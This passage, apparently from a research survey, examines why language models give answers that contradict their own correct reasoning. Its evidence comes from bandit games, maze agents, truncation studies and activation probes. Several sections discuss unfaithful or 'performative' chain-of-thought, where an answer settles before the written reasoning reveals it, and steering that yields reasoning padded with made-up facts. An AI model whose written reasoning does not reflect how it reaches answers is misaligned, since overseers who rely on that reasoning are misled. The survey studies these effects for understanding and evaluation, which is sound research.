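Rao and colleagues also showed Claude the reasoning from its 31 errors in a new conversation. Claude read off the right value all 31 times. With a sample this small, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten.

Any second attempt would probably fix some of the errors, because many of them were unstable. At temperature zero, 46% of the errors recurred. At that rate, which is only a rough guide, Claude would have failed about 14 times in the new conversation. It didn't fail once, so seeing the finished working evidently helped more than just trying again.

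Rereading can work less well when the wrong answer is still in the text. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models school maths problems with correct working that ended in a wrong stated answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. A 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-4, did so in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in about 1%. When Garcia removed only the answer line, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 96% of the problems right. So even a small model can usually work out the answer from the steps, but a wrong answer stated at the end can override them.

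It also matters whose words the model takes the text to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

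A model that overcame 80% of the errors in a user's message and 40% of the same errors in its own reply would have a blind spot of 50%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Claude Sonnet 4, which made the 31 logic errors, had a blind spot of 41.4%, so it overcame about 59 errors in its own reply for every 100 it overcame in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average, so they evidently had the ability to correct many of these errors but weren't using it.

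A new conversation removes this disadvantage, since the model now receives its old working as somebody else's text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing a model's output in a separate session partly for this reason, though it doesn't measure the blind spot directly. The gains can be small. When Tsui showed models errors they had made naturally and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Claude got 31 out of 31 on a much easier task, since it only had to read the result of good working rather than find a fault in bad working.

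That difference limits what the recovery shows about understanding. Someone who had never seen TARN's truth table could read "True" off the last line, and so could a simple search program. The original outputs are better evidence that Claude could use the definition, because in them it applied the table correctly seven times in a row under an invented name. The recovery also shows that the result was readable and that Claude could report it under other conditions. This makes the wrong answer look more like a failure of performance than of competence.

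It does not show that the right answer was available to Claude when it answered False. The new conversation is a separate computation on a different text, possibly with different instructions. To find out what was available in the original run, researchers would have to examine the model's activations or token probabilities at the point where it answered.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, measured such probabilities in Qwen3-32B, in conversations where a user kept disputing correct answers. Sometimes the model's reasoning stayed right while its answer changed to a wrong one. In 84% of those cases, the right letter was still the most probable next token just after the reasoning. But regenerating the answer to match the reasoning lowered the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, because the reasoning now also contained the wrong option the user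 had been pushing. In the logic test, nobody disputed Claude's answers, so its errors need another explanation. Its working also contained no wrong answer from a user that could mislead it on a second reading.

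## Games in which a model works out the best move and plays another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2026), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues had Google's Gemma 2 27B play a game of choosing between buttons. In about 90% of its turns, the model worked out which button a standard rule favoured, but it then usually pressed a different one. Claude's errors on the logic problems were rarer, reaching only 7% at the worst depth. Gemma's errors also mostly took one form, in which it went back to a button it had already tried when the rule called for a new one.

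Schmied and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and doing. They have good evidence that the model fails to play the best move, but their evidence that it knows the best move is weaker, because the model could pass their test of knowledge quite easily and the reasoning in the one full output they print contains the mistake.

### The bandit game and the rule for playing it

The game is called a multi-armed bandit, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. Each button gives a random reward around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. On each turn the player presses one button and sees the reward, trying to collect as much as possible in a set number of turns. A player who always presses the button with the best record so far may miss a better one that has a worse record or hasn't been tried.

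The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, is a well-known way to balance the two. It gives each button a score:

score(a) = mean(a) + α √(ln t / N(a))

Here mean(a) is the average payoff from button a so far, N(a) is the number of times the player has pressed it, t is the number of turns so far, and α sets how strongly the rule favours exploring. The second term is a bonus for rarely pressed buttons. If the player has not yet pressed button a, N(a) is zero and the rule treats that button's score as infinite, so a player who follows the rule tries every button once before comparing them.

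Suppose that after five turns a player has pressed red three times, for an average of 0.5, and green twice, for an average of 0.3, but has never pressed blue. With α set to 1, the scores are:

| Button | Presses | Average payoff | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.23 |
| Green | 2 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Blue | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

The rule picks blue, which Schmied and colleagues call the optimal move. They call a move "greedy" if it has the highest score among the buttons already tried, and "other" if it is neither optimal nor greedy. Here the greedy move is red. If α were √2, green would score 1.57 and red 1.54, so green would be the greedy move even though red has the higher average reward.

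Once the player has tried every button, the greedy move and the optimal move are the same, and the researchers count it as optimal. So a greedy error can occur only while at least one button remains untried.

### Right scores and wrong buttons

The researchers prompted Gemma to write down the UCB rule, compute the score of every button and choose accordingly. The model played 64 games of 50 turns each, for a total of 3,200 decisions. For each turn, the researchers extracted the scores from the reasoning text, checked whether the top-scoring button was the right one, and then classified the button the model pressed.

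| | Greedy move | Optimal move | Other move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right top button in the reasoning | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Wrong top button in the reasoning | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

These percentages are shares of all decisions. The main text says that 87% of the model's rationales were correct and that "even for correctly computed rationales" it chose the greedy move 58% of the time and the optimal move 21% of the time, which a reader could mistake for percentages of the correct rationales. The introduction gives 64% for greedy moves after a correct rationale, which follows from the table's figures (58.1 divided by 90.3 is 0.64). By the same calculation, the model made the optimal move after 24% of its correct rationales and some other move after 12%.

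The share of correct rationales also varies within the paper, from 87% in the main text to 89% in the appendix and 90.3% when the table's cells are added up. Schmied and colleagues gave both 87% and 89% in their first version, from April 2025, so the higher figure is not a later correction. The table above comes from the 2026 conference version, and its figures are the best ones to use because they reproduce the 64%.

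Random sampling probably doesn't explain so many errors, because the paper's default evaluation temperature was zero. But the 3,200 decisions are not independent evidence, since a model that never tries blue repeats the same mistake on every later turn. Greedy moves made up 65.3% of all decisions, and each one requires an untried button, so at least one button was still untried on at least about 33 of the 50 turns in an average game. A player following the rule would have needed only one turn per button to try them all.

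### A contradiction inside the reasoning

Schmied and colleagues print one of Gemma's outputs in full. The model had so far pressed blue four times, green seven times and no other button. It wrote out the formula correctly and gave blue a score of 1.17, green a score of 1.47 and the remaining buttons infinite scores, adding that it would explore those later. On the next line it wrote that green had the highest score, and it pressed green.

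Both finite scores are wrong. By the model's own formula, blue should have scored about 1.58 and green about 1.62. The researchers ignored errors like these, since square roots and logarithms are hard to do without a calculator, and checked only the top button. That is a fair choice, but it makes the test easy to pass while any button is untried, as was the case for every greedy error. The model only has to write "infinite" next to an untried button, whatever the other scores are.

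The line saying that green had the highest score is false and contradicts the line above it. The model's move agrees with the false line. Song and colleagues required every step to be correct, and by that standard this is wrong reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Someone who read only the end of the working would see no mismatch with the move. In Claude's logic errors, by contrast, the last written step gave the right value and only the stated answer was wrong.

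If this output is typical, many of the greedy moves came from an error between the list of scores and the choice. The paper does not report how often the model stated a false conclusion, or how often it stated the right one and then made a different move.

Schmied and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the prompt was unclear. In preliminary experiments, they told the model to follow the rule strictly, to prioritize untried buttons and to treat an infinite score as better than any other, but the results stayed similar.

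The greedy move may not have been a bad one. The instructions told the model to maximise its total payoff over 50 turns, and the UCB rule can spend too long exploring in so short a game. With 20 buttons, the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, without extra training, ended with less regret (the payoff lost by not always pressing the best button) than UCB. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short game. Chen et al. (2026), in *When Greedy Wins*, similarly found that models trained to imitate UCB outperformed it by exploring less. The "best move" here is therefore the one UCB picks, and Gemma's clearest failure was not following that rule as instructed.

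### Making the model explore

Gemma tended to stick with familiar buttons even when nobody asked it to compute scores. With written reasoning, the two larger Gemma 2 models tried about 65% of the buttons in 10-button games, and the smallest, with 2 billion parameters, tried 40%. Without it, all three tried only about 25%. They mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten turns, and doubling the length of the game made no difference. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families levelled off similarly.

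This looks like a habit that overrides the calculation. The wording of the game also affected the habit. When the researchers replaced the coloured buttons with numbered options, the 27-billion-parameter model tried almost 90% of the ten options. The underlying problem was the same, so a player reasoning only from the payoffs would have explored equally in both versions.

Forcing the model to try every button once at the start of the game gave the largest improvement. In their 2025 version, Schmied and colleagues wrote that the 27-billion-parameter model then "almost closes the gap" to UCB. The conference version omits that phrase from its discussion of the result but still concludes that models act almost optimally when they have enough information.

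This suggests that the model's main fault was avoiding untried buttons, since it could evidently choose well among buttons whose payoffs it had seen. It does not show that the model had begun to act on its scores. With no untried buttons left, a greedy error is impossible by definition, and a model that ignored its scores and favoured buttons with good records would also improve.

The other main remedy was reinforcement learning. The researchers had the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters play many games, writing their own reasoning, and rewarded them according to their payoffs. Over 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the smaller model tried in the ten-button game rose by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing a new button raised that share from about 50% to 70%. The main text reports lower regret for both models, but in one comparison in the appendix, the untrained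 9-billion-parameter model did better than the trained one.

Rewards can change the habit, which suggests that it came from earlier training and isn't a fixed limit on what such models can do. But a model gets the extra reward directly for trying new buttons, so it can do so without learning to connect a score to a choice.

The paper's abstract also reports that this training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but the experiments don't show this directly. The researchers measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they chose because the two smaller ones struggled to compute the scores at all, and they did not retest it after training. The smaller models played better after training, but the paper doesn't measure whether their moves agreed better with their calculations.

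*PaperGuide* (2026), which trains a small model to read scientific papers efficiently, measures how often a model acts on its correct calculations in a three-button version of the same test. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose the right button after 41.6% of its correct calculations. After training, this rose to 50.3%, but random choice would be right a third of the time. The model calculated correctly on only 13.7% of turns before training and 16.5% after, so both results come from small and perhaps unusual sets of decisions.

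Schmied and colleagues also trained models to imitate UCB from 32,000 recorded games. One version learned from the moves and the written calculation, and the other from the moves alone. Both had about as little regret as UCB. A model can therefore learn to choose UCB's moves without writing out the calculation, whereas Gemma wrote out the rule and then played a different move.

### Earlier reports of a knowing-doing gap

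The phrase "knowing-doing gap" came into this research from studies of harder games. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six games, including NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. The best model at NetHack, o1-preview, averaged 1.5% progress. The paper used the phrase for GPT-4o's behavior, because it often died from eating rotten food although it correctly described such food as very dangerous when asked.

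*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) used the phrase a month later and linked it to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea of "know-how". Its example was chess, which models could discuss in expert detail but played badly. The models lost most of their games even against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which the researchers weakened further. Showing the models complete games by a strong player did not help.

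In both cases the knowledge and the action came from different outputs. A model that calls rotten food dangerous when asked may fail to recall this during play, while it is processing a long record of moves and a map. Ruoss and colleagues also discarded the models' reasoning text before scoring the moves, so their results can't show whether a model reasoned its way to a good move and then made another. The button game was an advance because the calculation and the move appear in the same output, a few lines apart.

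Newer systems have the problem too. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) paired each decision in a set of game-like tasks with separate factual questions about the same situation. The strong systems, including a reasoning model, erred mainly by making bad decisions even when they could answer the factual questions. Some failed to combine the facts, some reacted to irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong next action.

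### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar gap inside a model. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, play a game in a small maze drawn in text characters, with a key, a locked door and a goal. The prompt on each turn includes the whole maze, the model's position and whether it has the key, but no record of earlier turns. The model writes some reasoning and then moves left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 games.

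To compare the model's moves with its beliefs, the researchers estimated those beliefs by training probes on its activations. The probes predicted where the model was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and their combined outputs gave a probability for every possible state of the game. The comparison also required the model's goals, which the researchers inferred from its moves using inverse reinforcement learning. This method finds the values for the different states that best account for those moves.

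The belief-action gap is the amount of value the model gives up, according to its own estimated beliefs and values, by making the move it made instead of the best one available:

R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

In this formula, a is the move the model made, a′ ranges over all four moves, T(s, a) is the state that results from making move a in state s, and g is the inferred value of a state. E is the average over possible states, weighted by the probabilities from the probes. In an invented example from the paper, moving up has an expected value of 3.95, but the model moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. The gap is 1.48, and it would have been zero if the model had moved up.

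The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. But the model's position became harder to read with probes after reasoning. On states absent from the probes' training data, their accuracy in identifying the exact square fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring a model's moves into line with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

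The fall from 0.467 to 0.268 probably overstates the improvement. When beliefs spread over more squares, the average values of the four moves tend to become more alike, which lowers R even if the model chooses no better. The researchers also report a measure that avoids this problem by comparing the model's move with the best move in each possible state before averaging. It fell only from 0.681 to 0.582, and only from 0.700 to 0.670 on states the probes were not trained on.

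The inferred values are also a poor measure of the model's preferences. On states held out from the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for a random guess among four moves. Some of the gap may therefore come from values that fit the model badly, and some of its fall after reasoning may come from values that fit better.

Three decisions are easier to interpret. In each, the model moved towards a blocked neighbouring square. When the researchers showed it the same maze and asked about that direction, it correctly answered all three times that the way was blocked. Three cases are not many, and the researchers picked them because they were failures. The model also answered in a separate run, so it may not have used the fact when it chose the move. The rotten food example in NetHack has the same limitation, although here the wall was on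 the screen in both runs.

Another analysis tracked the model's preferred move by repeatedly interrupting its reasoning and forcing a choice. In all 1,276 decisions, the choice forced at the last interruption matched the move the model went on to make, so the moves in this set were not slips at the last token. The preference had typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

In a smaller set of decisions, the researchers also asked the model six factual questions at each stage, about nearby walls, the key and the door. Its preferred move changed from good to bad 161 times, and in 66 of those cases it answered all six questions correctly both before and after the change. So its choice often got worse without any detectable error about its immediate surroundings, though it could have been wrong about things the questions didn't cover, such as the route to the key.

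### Giving the model someone else's reasoning

Okcu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning text influenced the move by transplanting it. They took the prompt from one decision, attached part of the reasoning from another in which the model had made a different move, and forced the model to choose a move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that went with the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much of the text they used. The model's original move for that prompt got 13% to 17%. Telling the model to disregard the transplanted reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

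The reasoning text clearly affects this model's moves, which counts against the idea that it picks them independently of its reasoning. But the transplant may have worked by misleading the model about where it was. Even the first tenth of a piece of reasoning was enough to redirect the move, and the early part mostly describes the maze. The model could have accepted a false description of its position and then chosen a sensible move for the position described.

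The researchers also added one sentence to the model's reasoning, saying, without any argument, that it should double-check and that its second-favourite move was correct. When the model had given less than 70% probability to the move it would eventually make, it switched to the suggested move every time. When that probability was at least 95%, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

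This may help to explain Gemma's output in the button game. There, too, the move followed an unqualified statement about which option was best, and that statement contradicted the evidence just above it. If a stated conclusion influences the move more than the working behind it does, one false statement is enough to produce a wrong move after a correct calculation.

Changing the model's activations directly had much less effect than changing its text. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a pattern associated with a particular move, the model made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random push. Replacing all the activations they targeted, across the last twelve tokens of the reasoning, produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. They caution that other edits might work better. Still, a probe's success in reading information from activations does not show that the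 information controls the move.

### Whether reciting a rule is knowing what to do

Gemma could have written out the UCB rule from memory without knowing how to use it. The formula is in many textbooks, and writing "infinite" for an untried button may be part of the recitation. If so, there was no gap between knowing and doing, because the model never knew that an infinite score means "press this one now". Its remark that it would explore the other buttons later fits this explanation well, since the rule requires trying every button once before repeating any.

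*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* gives this objection some support from a different game, ALFWorld, in which a model carries out household tasks through text. One system it tested, JEV, read the game state almost perfectly. Telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, which no amount of extra facts could do. JEV lacked knowledge of what to do next, so describing this as knowing without doing makes its knowledge sound more complete than it was.

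The usual reply is that training can improve a model's play without teaching it the rule. The reinforcement learning in the button game rewarded the models for their payoffs and never showed them UCB. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* describes a related method that repeatedly trains a model on its own low-regret games, without giving it a known algorithm to copy. If models can learn to explore from their own games, they may have had much of the required ability before training.

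The reply is weaker than it looks, because a model that learns to explore through 30,000 rounds of rewards may have acquired a new habit without better understanding what a score is for. The models that improved were also different from the one that had calculated the scores correctly. *PaperGuide* provides the only direct measurement of the gap before and after training, and it reports a modest change.

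The failed prompts are better evidence that Gemma had a habit it couldn't easily override. Schmied and colleagues gave it the missing information, that an infinite score beats any other, and it still pressed familiar buttons. This evidence is not decisive, because a model can receive an instruction without being able to apply it.

A simple test would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could give Gemma its finished list of scores in a new conversation, without the record of past payoffs, and ask which button the rule picks. Claude passed a test of this kind on all 31 of its logic errors. If Gemma named an untried button, it would understand the scores well enough to use them, and its errors would likely come from favoring buttons that had already paid out. If it named green again, the 90% would mostly measure how well it can recite.

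## When the answer is settled

If a model correctly writes 68 and then wrongly answers C, its answer may have been settled before it wrote 68, too early for the correct line to affect it. To find when an answer is settled, researchers cut the reasoning short or read the model's activations. In the reasoning models they have tested, the answer is often settled well before the reasoning ends. There is weaker evidence that the remaining text has no effect on the answer, and the main study of this question appears to have left out reasoning that ended in a wrong answer.

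### Stopping the reasoning early

One way to find out when an answer settles is truncation. Researchers take a finished piece of reasoning, keep only its first sentence, add a prompt that makes the model answer at once, and record the answer. They repeat this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. An invented run on the arithmetic problem might look like this:

| Sentences kept | Forced answer | Probability of that answer |
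|---|---|---|
| None | D | 0.34 |
| 1 | D | 0.38 |
| 2 | B | 0.47 |
| 3 | B | 0.96 |
| 4 | B | 0.95 |
| All 5 | B | 0.97 |

After the third sentence, the model is nearly certain of B and would give that answer whether or not it wrote the last two. The third sentence is therefore the commitment point.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) to look for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is fixed. Their model wrote roughly four sentences of reasoning per question. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

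They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and let the model continue. In one case the mistake led to a result of 6%, which was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although another option, 7.2%, was slightly closer. The mistake had changed the model's answer, so a model can rely on its reasoning and still give an answer that doesn't match it.

A forced answer shows what the model would output if it had to stop at that sentence. The model may not have already reached that answer, because the prompt itself pushes it to choose one.

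### Where the commitment point falls

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied truncation to three reasoning models on maths problems, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. For each sentence i they recorded a step confidence pᵢ, the probability that the model gives to the first token of its forced answer. The gain from that sentence is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

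and they define the commitment point as the sentence with the largest gain. In the invented run, this is the third sentence, with a gain of 0.49.

In 3,119 pieces of reasoning by gpt-oss-20b, the largest gain from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Depending on the set of problems, Gemma 4's commitment point came after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b's came after 43% to 68%. The position depended more on the model than on the task. The models often began sentences with words like "wait" and "but" both before and after the commitment point, so a reader can't use these words to tell whether the answer is still open.

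The researchers excluded a lot of reasoning from the analysis. They dropped cases in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped cases in which two different answers began with the same token, as 49 and 420 can, because the step confidence doesn't distinguish such answers. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, 57% of Gemma 4's reasoning had this overlap.

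The most important rule here is that the correct answer must gain 0.5 in probability. Applied literally, this rule would remove nearly all reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, because the correct answer is unlikely to have gained that much in those cases. The published commitment points therefore mostly describe how models reach right answers. Models may settle on wrong answers just as early, but these figures don't establish that.

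The main text treats step confidence as the model's confidence in whatever answer it would give at that step, while the appendix treats it as confidence in the eventual final answer. Under the main text's definition, the largest gain in confidence could be in an answer that the model later drops.

### Changing the text on either side

If the answer is fixed at the commitment point, altering the text after that point should change the answer less often than altering the text before it. Scalena and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 reasoning by shifting some of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers before the point, and in 95% when they altered a fifth of those after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%.

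The design exaggerates the difference between the effects of altering early and late text. When the researchers altered the early text, they also deleted everything after it, so the model had only damaged reasoning to work from, but when they altered the late text, they left the early reasoning intact. Even so, altering half of the late numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, which makes it unlikely that the late text has no effect.

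Another difficulty with such tests is that altering the text can alter the stated answer. Garcia examined this in worked solutions to school maths problems that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 76 percentage points, while corrupting the first or middle third did no harm. Most of the drop came from changing the answer line rather than the final reasoning steps. When Garcia removed that line and corrupted the last third again, accuracy fell by only 4 points.

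Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with 300 problems for each combination. The table gives the same model's accuracy.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The model did far better when it was given bad working and a right answer line than when it was given good working and a wrong answer line. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern, but the 32-billion-parameter model in Garcia's tests rarely followed a wrong answer line.

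Removing the answer line can itself cause errors. In one version, Garcia replaced the line with a sentence about verifying the computation, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then put the wrong sign on 94 of 100 answers. Garcia recommends that corruption studies check how well the model does from the question alone, record where the text states the answer, and corrupt each part of the text in turn.

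The commitment-point test could have the same flaw. The sentence where confidence jumps may be the one that first states the answer. If so, changing numbers up to and including that sentence would sometimes change the stated answer itself, while changing later numbers would leave that statement intact.

In Garcia's tests, fewer than 5% of final answers were fixed early in the text, which also seems to conflict with the early commitment points. The type of text may explain the difference. A short solution to a school maths problem tends to reach its answer in the last line, but a reasoning model often reaches an answer and then spends many paragraphs checking it.

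### A correct line after the commitment point

Suppose a model makes an early mistake in the arithmetic problem and commits to C in its third sentence. It then checks its work and correctly gets 68 in the fifth sentence. If late text has little influence, the model will still answer C. Its reasoning will contain the right result, but that result will not have affected the answer.

Stopping the reasoning at different points and forcing an answer could show whether the model committed to C early or reached B and then gave the wrong letter because of a random draw. If it committed early, the forced answer would be C at every stop from the third sentence on, including the stop just after the 68. If it reached B, the forced answer after the 68 would be B.

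The effect of a late 68 probably depends on how the text presents it. Garcia's smaller models usually followed an explicit answer line, and in the maze game, adding one sentence often changed gpt-oss-20b's move even when its choice was nearly certain. A plain statement that the answer is 68 might therefore change an answer the model had settled on early, while the same number in the middle of a check might not. Scalena and colleagues caution against calling the late text useless, since they measured only its effect on forced answers.

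### Right answers lost during reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it as it keeps reasoning. Truncation tests on Gemma 4 12B in 2026 used 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 198 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On 14.9% of all the questions, the model would have answered correctly if stopped at some point in its reasoning, but ended with a wrong answer. The share was 12.2% on MMLU-Pro and 28.8% on GPQA-Diamond. The overall figure was 4.3% under a stricter count.

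The model tends to lose the right answer on the same questions. When it restarted, it lost the right answer again on 46.8% of them, far more often than on questions it had first answered correctly or had got wrong throughout. One proposed explanation is "fragile correctness", a state in which the model favours the right answer but further reasoning can easily lead it to a different one.

The obvious objection is that the model was guessing. If it tried three of four options in random order and settled on the third, then half the time it would try the right answer and abandon it. Guessing would also explain why the losses were more common on GPQA-Diamond, which is harder and has fewer options per question. The reruns don't rule out guessing, because a model that has to guess on a question once will probably have to guess again.

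A defender of fragile correctness can reply that, on about a quarter of the questions, the rerun again lost the right answer after giving it a probability above 0.9. This makes random guessing less likely, but a forced answer can look confident and still be a passing guess. In Scalena and colleagues' data, gpt-oss-20b's intermediate wrong answers on maths problems had an average probability of 0.69. It would help to know how often Gemma's forced answers are right when their probability exceeds 0.9. If they are right nine times in ten, a lucky guess is a poor explanation for most of these cases.

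Another proposal is to resample from the point where the model had the right answer. Researchers would keep the reasoning up to that point, remove the prompt that forced an answer, and let the model continue several times. If most continuations ended in a wrong answer, the right answer was fragile at that point. Rerunning the whole question can't show this, because the results mainly reflect how hard the question is.

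But a model that had chosen the right option by luck would also abandon it in most continuations. A better test would include wrong answers that the model held with equal confidence at similar points. If the model abandoned right and wrong answers equally often, then an answer's being right would have had no effect on whether the model kept it.

Stopping the model in time has proved difficult. A probe that predicted when Gemma was about to lose a right answer raised accuracy on the affected questions by at most 5.2%. Better stopping rules could help larger models too, because extra reasoning sometimes lowers their scores. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro at its maximum reasoning setting than at the setting below.

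A model can lose the right answer even when its written reasoning agrees with its final answer. The reasoning may go on to argue for the wrong option, or the right answer may have appeared only when the prompt forced the model to answer, and never in its own text.

### Correct solutions that models do not adopt

Models sometimes fail to adopt the right answer even when researchers insert it into their reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) gave three reasoning models competition problems from AIME 2024. They split each model's reasoning into thoughts at words like "wait". After each thought, they inserted a complete correct solution, worded as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

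The models often went on for thousands of tokens, doubting or discarding the solution. On one problem, the smallest model almost always ended with a wrong answer even though the right one was in its context. In another case, a model accepted the correct answer nearly 3,000 tokens after receiving it, citing a lack of time as a reason. The researchers saw only two cases in which a model first rejected the solution but later accepted it consistently for the rest of its reasoning.

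These examples show that a correct solution can appear in the reasoning text without determining the answer, but the paper gives no overall rejection rate, so we can't tell how often this happens. Its main measure is the number of extra tokens, which includes those used for sensible checking. A model that cannot solve a problem has little basis for accepting a solution that suddenly appears in its text, and a model that accepted every inserted solution would also accept the wrong ones.

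von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, studied the opposite case, in which the inserted material was wrong or irrelevant. They interrupted nine open-weight reasoning models at five points and added such things as a faulty step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models mostly recovered and gave the right answer. Insertions near the start did more harm than later ones, which fits the finding that answers often settle partway through.

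Short expressions of doubt, such as "let me check", played a large part in the recovery. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning in a style with fewer of them, accuracy fell. The same doubt could lead a model to reject a correct solution. The two studies also used different problems. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models could solve, while the models that received the solutions could not solve some of the AIME problems. A model is probably better at judging an inserted step when it can work out the answer itself.

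### Reading the answer from activations

Truncation relies on what a model says when forced to answer. A probe reads the activations directly. To train one, researchers run the model on many questions, save the activations at a chosen place, and label each example, for instance with 1 if the final answer was "yes" and 0 if it was "no". The simplest kind of probe then computes

ŷ = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until ŷ is close to the labels. The researchers then test the probe on questions it has not seen.

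A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label, but this information may not be what the researchers had in mind. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) warns that a probe trained across many questions to recognise correct reasoning may partly be picking up differences between the questions. If easy questions usually get right answers, a probe that detects easy questions will seem to detect correct reasoning. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information, as the failed attempts to steer gpt-oss-20b through its maze illustrate.

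In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether models settle on an answer before their text reveals it. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on a cleaned-up version of MMLU and on the harder GPQA-Diamond. At each stage of the reasoning, they compared a probe's prediction, the answer the model gave when made to stop and answer, and the judgment of another language model, which read the text so far and could say that it didn't yet point to an answer.

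Simple probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance. Probes that combined activations from many tokens worked much better. On MMLU, they could predict the final answer from the beginning of the reasoning, long before the language model reading the text could. On 215 of 522 questions, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. One of these was a history question about the term "New World Order". DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

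The results on harder questions were different. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond, so on the hard questions the answer became readable in the text about as fast as in the activations. For GPT-OSS, the difference fell less, from 0.435 on MMLU to 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

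Boppana and colleagues found that whether a model settled on an answer early depended on the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues found that it depended mainly on which model was used. The findings may differ because of the questions each study chose. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, and these are probably the ones where an answer is readable from the start.

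The researchers call the reasoning "performative" when the answer is settled early. Someone who knows a historical fact at once can still sincerely write out why the other options are wrong, so such reasoning isn't necessarily a pretence, although the word suggests it is. The probes predict the answer DeepSeek-R1 will give, whether right or wrong, so they can show that it had settled on an answer but not that it knew the correct one.

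To test whether an early answer affects the final one, researchers can push the activations along the probe's own weights, a technique called steering. In one experiment, Gemma 2 9B had to judge whether sentences about sport were plausible. Strong steering sometimes produced correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. In one output, the model correctly wrote that Frederik Andersen is a hockey player and that crossing the blue line is a hockey term, then called the sentence about him crossing it implausible. GPT-4 sorted 69 steered outputs and found that 34 had true premises and an answer that didn't follow from them, while another 31 had made-up facts that supported the answer. Such strong steering may disturb much else in the model, so the experiment shows that an answer set in advance can override correct reasoning, but not how often that happens without steering.

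### Right answers that models encode but do not give

Researchers can also use probes to look for a right answer when the model gives a wrong one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the activations at the words that state the answer, to separate right answers from wrong ones. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. This helped little when the model usually answered correctly. When the model mostly gave a wrong answer, or did not favor the right one, using the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions.

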